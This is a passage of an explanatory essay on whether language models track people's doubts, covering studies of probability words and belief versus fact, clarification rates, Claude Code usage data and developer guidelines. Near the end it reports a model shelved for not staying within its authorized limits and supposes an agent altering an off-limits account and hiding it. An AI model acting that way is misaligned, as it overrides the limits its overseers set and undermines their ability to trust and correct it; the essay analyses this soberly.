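A better test would run the missing Minecraft comparison, between an assistant that plans with probabilities and one that plans with only the most likely house. Researchers could also change the plan halfway through and make some mistakes permanent. Suppose a correct block earned one point and a wrong block lost ten. An assistant that was 60% sure of a block would expect to lose 3.4 points by placing it, so it would wait. The assistant with only a best guess would place the block. If the first assistant did better, its uncertainty would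 be the reason. That would show only that uncertainty helps in this design. Another design might do as well without it, for instance by following a rule never to place a permanent block without the player's approval.

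## What tests and records of use show about language models

Many people use language models as assistants, though nobody gave the models a list of what each user might want or be unsure of. The models may have learned to track people's doubts anyway, because people often express doubt in the training text. Researchers have tested for this ability, and logs of ordinary use record how often models stop to ask questions.

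### Doubts that people state

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people and ten language models questions such as how probable Sonia thinks rain is if she believes it is unlikely to rain today. At first they used statements that nobody could check, such as that someone's boss has two pets. Each answer's score was the percentage of people's answers that gave the same number for that expression. Always giving the most common number for each expression would have scored 27.6. The average person scored 17.6 and GPT-4 scored 24.4, and seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average person.

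The models' scores fell by 4.3 points on average with trivia, where they had information about whether the speaker was right. People's scores fell by 0.9 points. The six best models rated the speaker's confidence about 7 points lower when a statement was false than when it was true, even though the speaker expressed that confidence in the same words, because the models were mixing the speaker's belief with their own information.

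Belem and colleagues show how this bias can distort a summary. They gave ChatGPT two passages in which scientists called a finding "probable". In its headline for the passage on human-caused climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude". For the passage linking vaccines to autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible" link. The second headline may do less harm, but it misreports how confident the scientists in the passage were. Despite this bias, four of the ten models, including GPT-4, matched the typical human answer more often than the average person did, even on trivia.

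Newer models interpret words for probability much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of eleven expressions conveys, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models gave most of the other expressions somewhat higher probabilities than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%, though people disagree about what that word means.

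Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number the word conveyed. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the first on average. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, was off by about 28, which is worse than answering 50 every time. But these questions had no speaker whose belief the model could confuse with its own, so the study doesn't show whether newer models still make the mistake that Belem and colleagues found.

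Mayank Kejriwal of the University of Southern California is more pessimistic about how models use such words. His article *'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI as it does to you* (2026) summarizes a study he published with two colleagues. He writes that a model might use "likely" for an 80% chance while a reader takes it to mean about 65%. The models' estimates also shifted when a prompt changed from English to Chinese, and often became more rigid when "he" changed to "she". Both studies find that models tend to use "likely" for higher probabilities than people do, but they differ on how serious the mismatch is. The age of the models may explain part of this difference, since an early version of Kejriwal's study, from 2024, tested GPT-4.

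### Beliefs that people state

An assistant also needs to recognize what a user believes, even when the belief is false. A team led by James Zou and Mirac Suzgun at Stanford tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onward were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. These models were better at separating belief from fact when the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that…", where their accuracy fell by only 1.6% for false beliefs.

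In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) looked for the cause using the Stanford team's questions, which have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. They tested 18 ways of expressing the belief on ten models whose weights are publicly available. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. The gap reversed with "I seriously doubt", as the models confirmed the user's doubt more often when the claim was false.

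Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction that either required the models to check the claim or forbade them to. The table shows how often the models gave the right answer when the claim was false.

| What the user says | No added instruction | Told to check the claim | Told not to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
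| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Because only the instruction changed, it must have caused the improvement. The models were often able to report what the user believed, but instead said whether the claim was true, which may be a reasonable reading of such an odd question. Even with the instruction, they got more than a third of the "vaguely remember" questions wrong, although that phrase is one of the plainest expressions of doubt on the list.

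The study tested only single questions and no closed frontier models, so its results may not apply to the best current assistants. If they do, the failure matters because a patient may doubt a correct diagnosis, and an assistant that acknowledges only justified doubts will miss the ones she most needs help with. The assistant should still check facts, because she also needs it to tell her when she is wrong.

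### Doubts that people only show

People don't always say how sure they are. Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, asked eight language models to infer speakers' certainty from three collections of conversations: negotiations over camping supplies, video calls between strangers, and exchanges between a customer and someone playing a booking system. Asked what sort of attraction he wants to visit, one customer replies, "I don't know, let's say a museum."

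After the negotiations and calls, participants rated their satisfaction or how much they liked the other person. For the bookings, crowd workers estimated the customer's satisfaction. Sicilia and Alikhani converted each rating into a probability expressing how certain the person was of being more satisfied, or liking the other person more, than would occur by chance. The model had to predict this probability from the conversation. In one video call, the probability was 27% and a Llama model predicted 90%.

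The best result was GPT-4o's on the booking conversations, where it explained 6.8% of the variance, meaning its squared errors were 6.8% smaller than those from always guessing the average. Its typical error was smaller by about half that percentage. If guessing the average were typically off by 28 points, GPT-4o would be off by about 27.

Even this small success depended on adjusting the models' predictions. The raw predictions were so badly scaled that their squared errors were nearly five times those of the constant guess. Sicilia and Alikhani used 100 examples to learn how to stretch and shift the predictions before scoring them. On the calls between strangers, the adjusted predictions explained 0.5% of the variance on average. People's own guesses explained 2.7% after the same adjustment, so the task was hard for people too.

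In a harder version of the task, the model had to consider both speakers' perspectives and predict how wrong one speaker was about whether the other liked him. Most methods did no better than guessing the average, and the models' predictions clustered near zero, as if the speakers were nearly always right about each other. Sicilia and Alikhani suggest that the models failed to distinguish the two speakers' states of mind.

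These scores are weak evidence about doubt in particular. A customer may be sure that he is only mildly satisfied, but the conversion would give him a middling probability, as if he were unsure. The test also didn't ask the models about the doubt in "I don't know, let's say a museum", which was about what the customer wanted and would have been much easier to detect. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The results show that those models read faint signs of people's feelings poorly, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a current assistant would notice that a user hasn't made up her mind.

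### Whether human and machine uncertainty are incompatible

Kejriwal thinks the mismatch over words has a deeper cause. In *Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, he claims that people and machines represent and communicate uncertainty in "fundamentally incompatible ways". He divides uncertainty into four kinds.

| | Internal | Communicated |
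|---|---|---|
| **Human** | Degrees of belief | Hedges such as "probably" |
| **Model** | Risk, meaning expected error | Wording that training on people's preferences has favoured |

According to the paper, people form degrees of belief through a grounded understanding of causes, while models form theirs by reducing their average error on training data.

Human and machine uncertainty have different origins, but that doesn't make them incompatible. Suppose a farmer looks at the sky and gives rain a 70% chance, and a computer trained on old weather records gives the same figure. If it rains on about 70% of the days when each gives that figure, the farmer can plan his harvest around both. The two would be incompatible in practice only if there were no reliable way to translate one into the other.

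Language models mostly succeed at translating uncertainty words into probabilities. Petridis and colleagues found that models rank the words in the same order as people do and give many of them roughly the same probabilities. The models' probabilities are usually too high, but a reader who knew this could adjust for it. Models' tendency to confuse a user's belief with the facts also does not seem fundamental, since one instruction greatly reduced it.

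Kejriwal's table is more convincing about the gap between a model's two kinds of uncertainty. Petridis and colleagues cite a review which found that a model's stated confidence is less reliable, and more often excessive, than the confidence researchers can calculate from the probabilities it gives to possible words. A user could know exactly what a model conveys by "likely" and still learn little about whether its answer is right. But this is a fault in how models report uncertainty, which developers may be able to reduce. Belem and colleagues mention a proposal to train models to use hedges that match their internal uncertainty.

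The human half of the table is also incomplete, because it treats people's internal uncertainty as degrees of belief. A woman who is torn between keeping her mother's house and selling it may have no degree of belief to report.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends a view close to Kejriwal's. It argues that language models lack the mechanisms of human judgment even when their outputs are accurate, calibrated or aligned in behaviour, so tests of those outputs can't refute the claim. The lack of these mechanisms matters to someone who thinks meaningful alignment requires real understanding, but if it never affects a system's behaviour, it is no obstacle for someone who cares about how the system treats people.

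Models may also share doubts better in words than in numbers. Kirchhof et al. (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents*, recommend that models use language to express uncertainty as more than a number. An assistant that says it can't tell which of two Thursday meetings to cancel is more helpful than one that reports being 50% sure, because the user knows how to reply.

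### How often models ask

A model can detect uncertainty without acting on it, so records of use are needed alongside tests. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) compared logs of people using language models with conversations between people, and found that the models were about a third as likely as people to initiate clarification and about a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request.

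These ratios are rough. A small language model labelled the turns, and in a check on 30 conversations, which included only seven clarifications, it was less accurate for clarifications than for most other categories. The human assistants were also booking hotels and trains, which can't be done without asking for dates and numbers of people. Someone helping a friend with an essay might ask less. Still, one would expect training on judgments of single replies to produce this gap.

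In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an analysis of how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. The Decoder reports in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that the agent stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. According to the software company Cosmic, on the most complex goals the agent asks questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupt it in 7.1%.

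The study compared the agent's questions with its supervisor's interruptions, not with the questions a human programmer would ask in the same job, so it doesn't show that the agent asks more than a person would. The figures also don't show whether the questions were necessary or whether the agent missed other occasions to ask.

The agent's reasons for stopping help identify the kind of uncertainty involved. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that 35% of stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% were to gather diagnostic information, and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Vague requests are the clearest cases of uncertainty about the person's goals, while diagnostic information concerns facts about the software. Offering a choice could reflect either kind of uncertainty, because the agent may not know which approach works better or which the user would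 prefer. If the same proportions held for the most complex goals, the agent would ask about a vague request in only about 2% of turns.

An agent's questions to its user matter more when people supervise it less closely. The Decoder reports that, among API users, some form of human oversight covered 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions in advance and intervene when something goes wrong, which protects them only from mistakes they notice in time.

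An assistant can also correct a mistake without representing any uncertainty. A paper in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a collection on machines that model other minds, describes SAMI, an assistant that has introduced students with shared interests to one another on a Georgia Tech course with more than 11,000 users. If a student writes that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, SAMI may record Seoul as her home and suggest people there. If she objects, a proposed addition to the system would find the faulty step and replace "Seoul" with "Atlanta". SAMI stores one location at a time and needs no probability for either. The method suits harmless errors that the user can see, but it would not help if SAMI had done something irreversible before she could object.

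### What developers tell models to do

Developers' written rules call for several kinds of uncertainty. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells them to look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to ask when the request is truly ambiguous. This requires some uncertainty about the person's goals. Anthropic also asks Claude to approach ethics as an open subject and to keep a calibrated uncertainty across moral views.

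But Anthropic doesn't rely on either kind of uncertainty to make Claude accept correction. Its constitution gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and Anthropic wants this to hold even if Claude's values are flawed or someone has persuaded it that resisting would be right. This priority works like the deference built into Nayebi's design, so an AI that followed it would keep accepting correction even if it became wrongly certain of what people want.

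OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* directs the assistant to ask if a request is markedly unclear. If the assistant mostly understands the request, it should make an attempt and may state its assumptions, which lets the user correct a wrong guess without having to answer a question first. As in the hotel example, the answer has to be worth the trouble of asking.

These documents describe how developers want a model to behave, and the model may not behave that way. They show that two leading developers treat asking about unclear requests as part of good behaviour, and that at least one doesn't want safety to depend on it.

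### Misreading a limit and ignoring it

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do.

A model can exceed its permissions because it misjudges what they cover or because it disregards them. Suppose a company lets an agent repair one customer's account, and the agent also changes the account of the customer's wife. It may have thought the permission covered the whole household, in which case more uncertainty about the company's wishes might have led it to ask. Or it may have registered that the second account was off limits and changed it anyway because that was the quickest way to finish the job. In that case, a better model of anyone's doubts would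 not have stopped it, because it already had the information it needed about what the company wanted.

Only the first explanation involves a failure to represent human uncertainty, and even then an unclear instruction might be at fault. The second involves giving too little weight to a known limit. The Reuters report doesn't show which of the two explains GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour, so the case isn't evidence that the model failed to grasp people's doubts.

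Developers could test whether an agent misunderstood a limit or disregarded it by changing how clearly they state the limit. If the agent stays within its scope once the instruction names the forbidden account, it probably misread the vaguer version. If it can state the limit correctly beforehand and still crosses it, or hides having crossed it, a firm rule, tighter permissions or different training would be more suitable. Making the agent more uncertain about what people want would be the wrong remedy.

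The same distinction limits what anyone can conclude from the models' popularity. People find language models useful even though the models tested read others' doubts poorly, but this doesn't show that an AI can be aligned without representing people's doubts. A counterexample would have to be aligned and have no representation of those doubts. An agent that finishes nearly all its tasks but exceeds its permissions in a few of them may be very useful without being aligned. A model that explains a few percent of the variance, or that can report a user's false belief when told not to check it, has some representation of what people think but uses it badly.

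It would also be hasty to blame models' misconduct on their poor grasp of doubt. Both might come from training that rewards finishing the task, which would discourage questions and encourage shortcuts. To show that the poor grasp is the cause, researchers would have to improve it without changing anything else and see whether the misconduct declined. Nguyen and Salim used an instruction to change how models reported beliefs, but they didn't measure whether the models then treated anyone better.

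Human performance suggests that an assistant doesn't need to read people's doubts very precisely. After strangers talked on a video call, their judgments of each other's feelings explained only 2.7% of the variance in those feelings. Yet strangers help each other every day, partly because they ask, apologize and put things right. Alon and colleagues doubt that AI should aim for human-like social intelligence, which developed under pressures that machines don't face, such as the risk of being cast out of a group. If alignment requires some grasp of people's doubts, a rough one may be enough, so long as the system asks when the stakes are high and follows the answer.
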